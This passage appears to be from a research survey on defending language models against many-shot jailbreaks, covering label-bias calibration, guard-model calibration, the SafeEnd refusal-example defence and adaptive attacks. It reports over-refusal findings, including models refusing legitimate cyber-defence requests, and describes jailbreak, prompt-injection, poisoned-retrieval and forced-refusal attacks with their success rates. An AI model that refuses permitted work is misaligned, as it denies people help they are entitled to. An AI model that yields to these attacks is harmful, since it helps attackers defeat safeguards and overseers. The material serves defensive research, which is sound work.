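Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B ranked the scenes best. Barrios and Barrios chose the threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It closed 45% of the gap between ranking scenes and judging them one at a time for Qwen3.5-2B, and 32% for LFM2.5-VL-3B. Some gap is unavoidable because picking the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one scene alone.

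The two models need shifts in opposite directions. Among the pairs that each model ranked correctly but did not label correctly, Qwen3.5-2B called both scenes safe in 280 of 288, while LFM2.5-VL-3B called both unsafe in 211 of 250. The size of the shift also depends on the instruction's wording. Across four instructions with the same meaning, the threshold part for Qwen3.5-2B ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points, so a constant measured with one instruction may be wrong for another.

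The unsafe photographs in the benchmark tend to be larger than the safe ones, which limits what these numbers can prove. Image size alone is enough to label 82.3% of the scenes correctly. The two best models seem not to depend on size, because padding every image to the same size barely changed their AUROC. On a cleaned set of 88 pairs, thirteen of the fourteen models still ranked better than they labelled, but the set was too small to confirm that the threshold caused part of any single model's errors.

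#### What a shared threshold repairs

Finding the best threshold requires labels, but batch calibration needs only the batch average. On the MSSBench pairs, where half the scenes are unsafe, batch calibration raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B from 69.8% to 76.9%, compared with 79.0% at the best threshold. It raised the accuracy of LFM2.5-VL-3B from 72.8% to 79.0%, compared with 79.1% at the best threshold.

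Across all fourteen models and five benchmarks, batch calibration raised balanced accuracy, the mean of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, by an average of 2.0 points. It was less dependable when a model was poor at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones, which AUROC measures. Of the thirteen model-benchmark pairs where it lowered balanced accuracy by more than a point, ten had an AUROC below 0.70.

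Contextual calibration, which used a plain gray image as the blank, did far worse. It lost an average of 4.5 points, and more than one point in 44 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark. This is probably because the gray image replaced the scene but left the request in place, so the correction subtracted the request's contribution. In a sixth benchmark, HoliSafe, many images appear with both a safe and an unsafe request, and only the request can separate the two. The correction lowered the AUROC of Qwen3.5-2B on this benchmark from 0.864 to 0.692.

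#### Why the repair depends on the mix

Because batch calibration splits any batch roughly in half, it helps less when unsafe scenes are rare. On the MSSBench pairs, it recovered a median of 66% of the threshold part when half the scenes were unsafe, but only 31% when one in ten was, over the models that ranked reasonably well. On another benchmark, VSCBench, the figure fell from 18% to −10%, meaning the correction made the labels worse.

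Barrios and Barrios also tried to estimate the share of unsafe scenes from the scores. After batch calibration, the estimate was between 49% and 51% for every batch, regardless of the true share.

A more promising alternative is to fix the threshold in advance, using the scores on a separate set of unlabelled cases. The table compares this method with the batch average for LFM2.5-VL-3B. ASIMOV is a benchmark of safety judgements for robots.

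| Test set and threshold | Balanced accuracy, half unsafe | Balanced accuracy, one in ten unsafe | Share flagged when all are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench, batch average | 78.7% | 72.8% | 61.4% |
| MSSBench, fixed in advance | 79.1% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| ASIMOV, batch average | 71.9% | 71.1% | 47.8% |
| ASIMOV, fixed in advance | 61.7% | 62.2% | 44.9% |

The mix did not affect the fixed threshold, but the threshold suited only one of the two test sets because the model's typical scores differ between them. A defender who measured the refusal prior on a fixed panel of reference requests would face the same risk if the panel did not resemble real traffic.

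Labelled examples allow a firmer guarantee. With a threshold chosen to miss about 10% of unsafe scenes, an average of the two models' scores stayed close to that rate on five benchmarks, but it accepted only 20% to 65% of the safe scenes, depending on the benchmark.

#### A separate threshold for each request

VSCBench has three safe and three unsafe photographs for each request, so Barrios and Barrios could use the average score of those six as the threshold for that request. Averaged over the fourteen models, balanced accuracy reached 77.2%, compared with 69.0% for a single batch average and 70.0% for the best shared threshold. The AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.834, which a single threshold for all requests could not have achieved.

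Shuffling the photographs between requests, while keeping three of each kind, lowered balanced accuracy to 70.3%, which suggests that the request mattered. A neutral input would not have been an adequate substitute for the photographs. On the MSSBench pairs, subtracting the score for a gray image or for no image recovered at most 30% of the pairs that models could rank correctly but that no shared threshold could label correctly.

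Applying the same idea to refusals would mean scoring harmless and harmful variants of each request after the suspicious prompt. That could correct some of the interaction between prompt and request. But the method needs both kinds of variant, because with only harmless ones it would flag some of them for scoring above their average.

### From a corrected label to a better answer

There is no published test on a chat model's own refusals, so the nearest evidence on whether a better label would lead to a better answer comes from a check in the same audit.

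Barrios and Barrios took 150 of the MSSBench pairs and had the two best models answer the requests as they would for an ordinary user, with no instruction to consider safety. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer warned of any risk. Qwen3.5-2B gave a warning for 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave one for about a quarter of each. When asked for a label, both models had scored the unsafe scene higher in at least 92% of these pairs. In the train example, both models explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track.

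The two tasks used different prompts, so part of the difference may come from the instruction to classify. Still, a model can have the information needed to label a request correctly and not use it when answering. Subtracting a bias from the label would not change that answer. A service could block the answer whenever the corrected label was "unsafe", but the chat model would then be acting as its own guard.

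### How well calibrated current guards are

Lek and colleagues measured thirteen guards on seven datasets that they had kept out of their own training data. The guards' average ECE ranged from 8.8% to 25.8%. Newer guards were not consistently better calibrated. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, had an average ECE of 9.5%, while its 2025 successor had 12.7% and the largest Qwen3Guard had 13.8%.

The lowest figure belongs to LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built themselves and which is the only guard in the comparison from 2026. Most guards read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard instead hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is

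ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". With the same weights, the reconstruction method gave an average F1 score of 86.0 across five datasets, compared with 79.2 when the model predicted the label directly. However, the training had optimised the reconstruction method, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

The gap between ranking and labelling also appears in these guards. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard separated harmful from harmless requests better than LLaDA-Guard across all thresholds, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 89.8 against 84.5. But at the standard 50% threshold, its F1 score was only 68.9, against 77.6 for LLaDA-Guard. A different threshold would probably help Qwen3Guard, but it might have to shift labels toward "safe", which a defender against attacks would not want. In the strict mode that Lek and colleagues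 used, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

Other errors depend on an answer's wording, and a constant correction cannot fix them. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased answers and gave the different versions to six guards. In their opening example, a guard rated the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% safe but another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 41% safe. When a guard was confident that the original answer was unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the label in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard, compared with less than 1% when it was confident that the answer was safe.

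They then fine-tuned the guards to give all versions of an answer a similar score. Using the average score as the target pushed the guards toward calling everything safe and lowered their accuracy. A more cautious target, which discounted a few unusually safe scores, raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average. The training also reduced ECE by up to 40%, although ECE was not its objective.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guards on thirteen datasets that included disguised requests, instructions hidden in documents, and attempts to extract confidential information. On average, Granite Guardian missed 59% of the inputs it should have flagged, GPT-OSS-Safeguard 49% and Qwen3Guard 46%. They wrongly flagged between 6% and 10% of the inputs they should have passed. Either a bias toward "safe" or an inability to recognise some of the attacks would produce this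 pattern. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it recorded only the guards' decisions.

Faulkner and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from other datasets and asked it to predict whether each decision was correct. Granite Guardian's decisions were correct 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4's predictions about them were right 84% of the time. Reversing each decision that GPT-5.4 marked as wrong would therefore have raised the guard's accuracy to 84%, but GPT-5.4 would then in effect be making the decisions.

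## Adding examples of refusal to the prompt

Label-bias correction leaves the attacker's demonstrations in place and subtracts their effect from the model's scores. A developer can also exploit the model's sensitivity to examples by adding some in which an assistant refuses. This needs no access to logits, so even a company that rents its model from someone else can do it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced SafeEnd, a defence that adds only one such example, the same one every time.

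### One refusal after the request

In the example, a user asks "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the assistant declines in two short sentences. SafeEnd puts this exchange at the end of the input, after the attacker's demonstrations and the real request, so it comes immediately before the model's answer.

The table gives success rates for many-shot attacks on HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. MUSE is a defence that fine-tunes the model.

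| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% |
| Ten refusal examples | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 14.5% |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% |

The attack succeeded only about 10% of the time against undefended GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and SafeEnd lowered that to between 4% and 5%. Two other attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, work up to a harmful request over several turns. With SafeEnd, both had a success rate of 0.0% on all four models and both sets of harmful requests, although Crescendo had reached 100% against an undefended GPT-4o. Oddly, SafeEnd stopped all of these more sophisticated attacks but let through about 4% of the cruder ones. Perhaps the refusal interrupts the escalation at an early turn, but the paper does not investigate this.

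SafeEnd's side effects appear small. On XSTest, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, Llama's rose from 8.0% to 8.4%, and Qwen's doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. By comparison, MUSE raised Llama's rate on XSTest to 28.0%. SafeEnd also hardly changed scores on ordinary tasks, and it added about 0.05 seconds to each answer.

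According to their caption, the main results come from attacks with 32 demonstrations. But in a separate test with 32 to 256 demonstrations, Qwen's undefended rate was 22.0% at 32 and reached 39.5% only at 256, while Llama's peaked at 63.5% with 64. The main results therefore seem to give each model's worst rate across these lengths. If so, SafeEnd's benefit for Qwen at 32 demonstrations is still large, but it is about 18 percentage points rather than 36.

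### Demonstrations as implicit fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence by treating demonstrations as a temporary fine-tuning of the model. They build on an identity from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the prompt and passes the result to a small neural network, whose first step is to multiply it by a matrix of weights, W. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for token x alone and A(C, x) its output when x follows context C. Then

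W × A(C, x) = (W + ΔW) × A(x)

where ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

In one dimension, suppose W is 2, A(x) is 1, and the context raises the attention output to 1.5, which makes the product 3. Without the context, a weight of 3 would have given the same product, so ΔW is 1. ΔW is only the weight change that would have had the same effect as the context; the model's actual weights stay the same.

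On this view, each harmful demonstration acts like a step of training on a harmful answer, and SafeEnd's refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction. To support this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tracked the model's internal state at the end of a fixed harmful request, using two axes fitted to harmful and harmless prompts. With one demonstration before the request, the state lay among the harmful prompts. It moved closer to the harmless prompts with 2, 4 and then 8 demonstrations, and lay among them with 16. This is decent evidence that demonstrations have a cumulative effect.

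The form of the equation does not show that the model is in effect being fine-tuned on harmful answers. Dherin and colleagues themselves note that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent, the standard training method, on a loss chosen to fit. They recover a familiar training loss only for a simplified kind of attention with hand-picked weights, and their experiments use models that learn linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the equation but leaves models trained on language to later work.

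Chen, Zhang and colleagues' own formula has a further problem. It makes the drift proportional to the average effect of the N demonstrations:

drift ≈ −(η / N) × Σᵢ (effect of demonstration i)

The theory was meant to explain why the attack grows stronger with N, but it implies that 64 similar demonstrations produce the same drift as 32 unless the step size η also grows with N. It also has to explain how one refusal outweighs dozens of harmful answers. The paper argues that safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's internal space, so that a single refusal has an unusually strong pull, but it does not measure that pull.

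### Why the last position works best

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried the same example in three positions on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the attacks' success rates for each position, next to the undefended rates from the main results.

| Attack and test set | No refusal added | Refusal at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
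| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

(AdvBench is another set of harmful requests.) The placement test is also labelled as using 32 demonstrations. If the undefended 63.5% was measured with 64, putting the example at the start may have helped even less than the apparent 5.5 points. The difference between putting it at the start and at the end is far too large for that to matter.

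The fine-tuning account does not predict this difference, because it adds up the effects of the examples, and a sum does not depend on their order. The paper's equation for the defence requires the added refusal to move the request's representation back, but a refusal at the end cannot do this. Each token in these models draws only on the tokens before it, so the appended refusal can influence the answer but cannot undo the attack's effect on the internal state at the request.

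Refusals barely rose on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. This is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, recency bias, which is a model's tendency to favour labels near the end of the prompt. If that tendency operated regardless of content, the model would have refused more harmless requests too.

Alternatively, the model may be responding to the appended example instead of the request. The input ends with a question about security checks and a refusal to answer it, while the real request comes just before them and has no answer. The model might repeat the refusal or say more about security. Llama Guard 3 would probably classify either answer as safe, and the result would be counted as a success for the defence.

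On ordinary prompts the model clearly does not do this. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 78.1% to 77.8% with SafeEnd, which would be impossible if it kept talking about security checks. But ordinary prompts do not open with dozens of exchanges in which every question gets an immediate answer. After such a pattern, a request with no answer followed by a question with one is unusual, and the model may well skip the request. The paper does not specify how the chat markers divide this text into turns, which could determine whether that happens.

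Work on ordinary tasks gives some reason for suspicion. Cobbina and Zhou moved five solved examples from the start of the prompt to a position after the question. The share of GSM8K answers that improved on the no-example baseline fell from 42% to 11% with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, but rose from 21.5% to 88% with the 70-billion-parameter version. So placing examples after a question can hurt one model and help another of the same family. However, those examples came from the same task as the question, and SafeEnd's example usually does not.

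An experiment that places a harmless question after the attacker's demonstrations and then appends the refusal would separate the explanations. If the model answers the question, it has assessed the request itself. If it refuses, recency bias is the likelier cause. If its answer is about security checks, it has answered the wrong item. The published results don't cover this case, because the over-refusal tests use standalone questions.

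Putting text last in the prompt may also matter more than making it an example. Barracuda's *New AI hacking technique* (2024), a security company's summary of Anthropic's work on many-shot attacks, describes a defence that puts a plain-language warning before and after the user's prompt. In one case, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Unlike an example of refusal, a warning doesn't demonstrate a response or contain a question that the model could answer by mistake. However, because the defence used warnings at both ends, the result does not show which one reduced the success rate.

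#### Did the attackers adapt?

The attacks tested against SafeEnd were adaptive only in a limited sense. Crescendo and X-Teaming choose each message based on the model's replies, but none of the attacks was designed around SafeEnd or tried to make the model disregard an appended exchange. Chen, Zhang and colleagues list more adaptive adversaries as future work.

The set-up may even have favoured the defence. For consistency, the harmful questions in the attacker's demonstrations all began with "How can I", as did the question in SafeEnd's example, but a real attacker has no reason to match the defender's wording.

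### Refusals before the request

The older and more common practice, called in-context defence, is to put a fixed set of refusals ahead of the request. Its results are mixed. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six open models, using XSTest's unsafe prompts and no attack. The defence lowered the share of unsafe prompts accepted by three models and raised it for the other three. The largest rise was in Mistral-7B, from 28% to 35%. The same examples also raised the share of safe prompts that Mistral fully refused, from 0.4% to 2.4%. A uniform shift toward refusal can't explain both increases, but with only about 200 prompts of each kind, chance could account for much of them.

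The effect of adding refusals also depends on the rest of the prompt. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines examples with two kinds of safety instruction: a role prompt, which describes the model as "a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and a task prompt, which tells it to "provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". Both also tell the model to refuse harmful requests. The paper tested six well-known jailbreak templates, such as asking the model to play an amoral character, but no many-shot attacks. The table shows the share of safe answers on AdvBench for each instruction, alone and with three refusals added.

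| Model | Role prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% → 96.9% | 93.1% → 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% → 97.7% | 92.7% → 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% → 99.1% | 96.5% → 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8% → 77.6% | 77.4% → 61.5% |

The paper's main result is that examples help role prompts by up to 4.3 points (4.5 in its abstract) and hurt task prompts by up to 21.2. The 4.3 and 21.2 figures come from a condition in which the three examples were harmless questions with ordinary answers. When the examples were refusals, the largest gain was 4.5 points and the largest loss was 15.9.

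The reported averages also overstate the contrast between role prompts and task prompts. For refusals, the paper reports an average gain of 2.2 points with role prompts and an average loss of 8.7 points with task prompts, but only the second figure includes the reasoning model. When all five models are included, role prompts show an average loss of 0.9 points. Across all four datasets in the study, the average effect was negative for every combination of instruction and examples, though the effects varied widely.

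Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw the model's attention away from a task instruction. It is unclear why the examples would distract from only one of these instructions, since both occupy the same place in the prompt. It is safer to conclude that adding examples of refusal can make a model less safe, and that developers have to test the exact combination of instruction and examples, especially with a reasoning model.

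#### Choosing the examples to fit the request

Fixed examples also tend to fail against attacks that they do not resemble. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, used Skeleton Key, an attack in which the user claims that the conversation is a controlled research setting. Averaged over three open models, the attack succeeded 53.4% of the time with no defence and about 41% of the time with fixed examples of refusal.

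Their alternative uses a pool of 50,000 harmful requests with refusals. For each new query, a separate model finds the four most similar requests and places them, with their refusals, before the query. When developers discover a new kind of attack, they add examples of it to the pool. With 100 such examples, Skeleton Key's success rate fell to 20.4%. For Skeleton Key and one other attack, 8 to 16 examples in the pool were enough for the model to find the right kind nearly every time.

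Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested a 50-shot attack, close to the kind at issue here:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 32.8% | 69.0% | 45.4% |
| Safety reminder, no examples | 9.8% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 21.3% |
| Fixed refusals | 14.5% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 20.3% |
| Retrieved refusals | 0.5% | 14.0% | 7.8% | 7.4% |

These figures seem to conflict with SafeEnd's placement test. As the method is written, the retrieved refusals come before the whole query, including the attacker's 50 demonstrations. They nearly eliminated the attack on Llama-3.1-8B, while SafeEnd's example at the start of the prompt had almost no effect on the same model. The two studies use different attacks and judges, and the retrieved examples are more numerous, better matched and accompanied by a safety instruction. Still, examples can evidently work in positions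 other than the last. The safety instruction is a task prompt, the kind of prompt that Wang, Yang and colleagues advise against combining with examples.

Retrieval increased the time for a set of exam questions from 49 to 81 seconds, and it needs a second large model in memory. Average scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. The paper reports no over-refusal test, which is a serious gap for this method in particular, because a harmless request that sounds dangerous will retrieve the refusals of the dangerous requests it resembles.

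### When adding and subtracting are the same

Write L(x, C) again for the log-odds of refusal when request x follows prompt C, and let e be the added refusal. The effect of the example is

a(x, C) = L(x, C with e) − L(x, C)

If a(x, C) has the same value for every request after a given prompt, adding the example has the same effect as a label-bias correction. It has the same limits and causes the same wrongful refusals.

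SafeEnd's effect does not look like a constant added to the log-odds of refusal. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, the fall in attack success from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama is a rise of about 3.7 in those log-odds. The same rise would take the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 9% to about 80%, but the measured rate was 9.2%. The calculation is rough, because average rates hide differences between prompts, but the gap is very large. Either the example acts mainly on harmful requests, which would make it better than any correction in this family, or it acts mainly when an attack has come before it, which would leave open how it affects a harmless request in a manipulated conversation.

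Adding an example of refusal can affect some requests more than others, so it can change which requests the model is most likely to refuse. Adding the same constant to every request's log-odds of refusal cannot. Suppose an attack has left a harmful request with a refusal probability of 0.22 and a harmless borderline one with 0.25. An example that adds 3 to the log-odds of the first and 0.5 to those of the second raises the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.35, so the model will probably refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. But an example can also make refusal less likely, as the reasoning model's results show, whereas adding a positive constant never does.

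A fixed example also has no mechanism for growing stronger as the attack gets longer, unlike a correction that the defender re-estimates after each prompt. Attack success rates with SafeEnd stayed at or below 4.2% from 32 to 256 demonstrations, but the extra demonstrations barely strengthened the attack, so the defence had little more to overcome. Without the defence, the attack on Llama had stopped improving at 64 demonstrations, and the attack's success rate on Qwen rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, which is only about 0.8 in log-odds.

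When there is no attack, a correction that subtracts only the change in label bias relative to an ordinary prompt has an advantage over an added example of refusal. The correction subtracts nothing, while the example stays in the prompt and can affect every conversation. A service could limit this effect by adding the example only after long runs of questions and answers, but it might then miss attacks that take another form.

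Scoring a range of requests after the same attack, with and without the example, would show how much a(x, C) varies. If the effect were uniform, subtraction would be better, because the developer can choose exactly how much to subtract and subtraction cannot distract the model from the request.

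## Attackers who know about the correction

A correction is only as good as its estimate of how far the prompt has moved the log-odds of refusal. Suppose the surrounding prompt lowers those log-odds by d for some request x, and the defender measures a drop of m. The corrected log-odds are then

s(x) − d + m

The correction is exact when m equals d. An attacker who wants a harmful answer benefits if m is too small, and a saboteur who wants to make a service useless benefits if m is too large. The proposal's third premise is that the defender can get m roughly right while one of them writes part of the prompt.

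### What each correction takes for granted

Contextual calibration assumes that the prompt affects a blank input and a real request equally. In the three-term notation, its error m − d is i(x, C) − i(N/A, C), the difference between two interactions. Guo and Yuan found that blank inputs often understated the bias in ordinary labelling, even though nobody had written the demonstrations to cause this error. The defender has to choose the blank input first, and an attacker who knows which one it is has a reason to look for prompts that make the error larger.

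Batch calibration assumes that the batch represents the traffic it corrects, and ordinary changes in the mix of requests already disrupt it on guard models. When strangers share a batch, each person's requests also affect the correction applied to everyone else's. Image-recognition researchers found this weakness in test-time adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a model to each batch of incoming data. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), targeted attacks on other people's images succeeded over 92% of the time when malicious images made up 5% of the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) treats a model queried by both attackers and ordinary users as the typical case. Test-time adaptation can change much more of a model than batch calibration, which subtracts one number per label, so the 92% figure does not apply to batch calibration.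 No published test seems to show how much an attacker who controls 5% of a batch could distort that correction.

A fixed shift is reliable only if the pressure toward compliance is bounded, and a long enough attack can exceed any constant. It also depends on prompt length having no effect of its own. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens, with no demonstrations. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, or about 2.5 in log-odds. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the starting rate according to its results section, a drop of 3.6 or 1.8 in log-odds. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may reflect confusion, since its score on harmless tasks also halved. Still, a constant chosen on short prompts could be far too small for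 one model at 200,000 tokens and unnecessary for another.

First-token scoring assumes that the model decides at the first token of its answer. Without an attacker, this is often nearly true. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* predicted refusals from a model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 in seven open models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" opens the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, although the format of the question affects how refusals develop. Wording identifies refusals less reliably than the internal state does. When *Refusal-Gated Decoding* compared answers with a list of known refusal openings, it missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of refusals, depending on the model. Most of these began with deflection, pushback or unfamiliar phrasing.

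An attacker benefits when the opening of a response does not match its outcome, and in some models this happens without an attack. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that two small DeepSeek reasoning models nearly always begin their response to a harmful request with "Okay" or "Alright", even if they later refuse. The researchers trained a single artificial token to encourage refusal and inserted it where the reasoning begins. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 37.3% to 2.2%, but requests with an optimised attack string still succeeded 25.3% of the time. They suggest that such attacks act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. A correction to the first token would come too late to fix that assessment.

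A model may also refuse a request at first and comply later in the conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested this by continuing to press agents after they had refused an unsafe request. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 later completed the request in at most 10% of these runs, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. For models like the last two, a defender would have to measure the label bias and correct for it again at every turn.

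### When the estimate is too high

An estimate that is too high by 6 would raise the log-odds of refusing a harmless request from −5 to 1, so the model would refuse it 73% of the time.

If the prompt contains only the attacker's own text, only the attacker is refused. The attack harms other people when the attacker's text enters their prompts or their batch, for example through a web page, a retrieved document or a shared average.

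Researchers have forced refusals in systems that use no correction. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of users' prompts by inserting an innocent-looking string of about 30 characters into them. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes planting documents in a database that a model consults, to make the model refuse a chosen question. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless images in ways people cannot see, and four guard models then rejected legitimate requests containing them 78% to 84% of the time. The image attack and the 97% result both required access to the guard's weights. A correction would give attackers another target, because one inflated estimate raises the log-odds of refusal for every request corrected with it.

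Wrongful refusals can also do more than inconvenience users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request came from someone defending a network. Three models refused 12.2% of them, even though no saboteur was involved. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. An attacker who could raise those rates during a real intrusion would weaken the defenders without obtaining any harmful answers.

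### Why fixed attack sets do not settle robustness

Many evaluations run a list of known attack prompts with and without a defence and report the difference. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared that procedure with one in which the attacker could try again, using 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The attacker was another language model, which wrote a prompt, read the reply, and revised the prompt up to nine times.

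They ran both conditions on four set-ups. A self-reminder adds a safety note after the user's message. Spotlighting puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat the text inside them as data. The layered defence uses both, then has the model reread its answer in a fresh context and replace it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
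|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The fixed prompts overstated the protection and also hid a difference between two defences. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder did equally well against the fixed prompts, but an attacker with ten attempts beat spotlighting almost twice as often as the self-reminder.

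This attacker did not know which defence it faced. In a sample of 100 behaviours on Qwen, it beat the layered defence on 48 when it could see the replies and on 41 when it could not. Most of the rise on Qwen therefore came from extra attempts.

Extra attempts would also help an attacker against a perfect correction. If the correction restores the log-odds of refusing a harmful request to 3, a model that samples its decision refuses 95% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%.

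Attackers who know the defence can do even more damage. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested four existing attack detectors on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two older 7-billion-parameter models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, then optimised attacks against each one with full access to its workings and the model's weights. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of these attacks.

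HiddenDetect, one of the four, resembles a refusal-prior measurement because it compares the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with a direction associated with refusing. It caught 83% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but at most 4% of those that were. The paper's own detector tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and it caught 76% and 85% of the attacks designed to evade it. An outside attacker might do better against this detector, because the attack could optimise only an approximation of its score and the same people designed both the attack and the detector.

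Attackers do not need the weights either. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) studied web pages that trick AI agents into actions such as downloading a malicious file. The attacker knew each defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and had ten rounds of feedback to refine each page. Average success was 91.87% across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 for agents that also read the page's code. These rates show that keeping only the weights secret gives little protection, but they are weak evidence of how often a correction would fail, because hijacking an agent is a different problem from weakening a refusal.

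*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating trusted text last looked strong against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. SafeEnd also depends on the last position and has not yet been tested against adaptive attacks.

### How a defender could respond

The most natural response is to take the measurement on a clean copy of the prompt that contains only the operator's text. The attacker cannot distort this measurement, but it also does not capture the attack's effect. It can supply the ordinary baseline C₀ or a constant for the model's built-in bias, but not the drop d.

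A clean copy is more useful if the defender can find the real request and put only that request in it. The model's log-odds are then L(x, C₀), which is s(x) by definition, so no correction is needed. This would work well against a plain many-shot attack, whose last question makes sense by itself. It works less well when the request depends on what came before, as in "now do the same for the second one". A defender also cannot discard the context of every long conversation.

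Evaluations can make clean copies look better than they are. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed WildGuard in front of two open models and sent them harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 when it read the disguised text, as it would in a real service, and 98 when the researchers gave it the original request. Another defence's largest measured benefit was 63 percentage points when it received the original requests, but only 3 when it received just what the attacker had sent. A test of clean copies therefore has to include the step that extracts the request, along with any mistakes made in that step.

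The defender can also keep the blank inputs secret or draw new ones for each conversation. Secrecy prevents an attacker from tuning a prompt to one blank input, but it doesn't stop demonstrations that change how the model responds to harmful requests without changing how it responds to any blank input. A varied panel of inputs that includes harmful requests is harder to evade, but it makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

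The defender can also limit the size of the shift. With a cap of 2, a false reading can raise a harmless request's log-odds of refusal from −5 to at most −3, where the model refuses it about 5% of the time. However, an attack that lowers the log-odds by more than 2 is then only partly corrected. A cap therefore protects ordinary users from saboteurs better than it protects the service from many-shot attacks. For batches, the defender can limit each input's influence on the average or use a median, which a small minority of extreme inputs can hardly move. *MedBN* (2024) presents a test-time adaptation method for image recognition that is designed to withstand malicious inputs in the batch.

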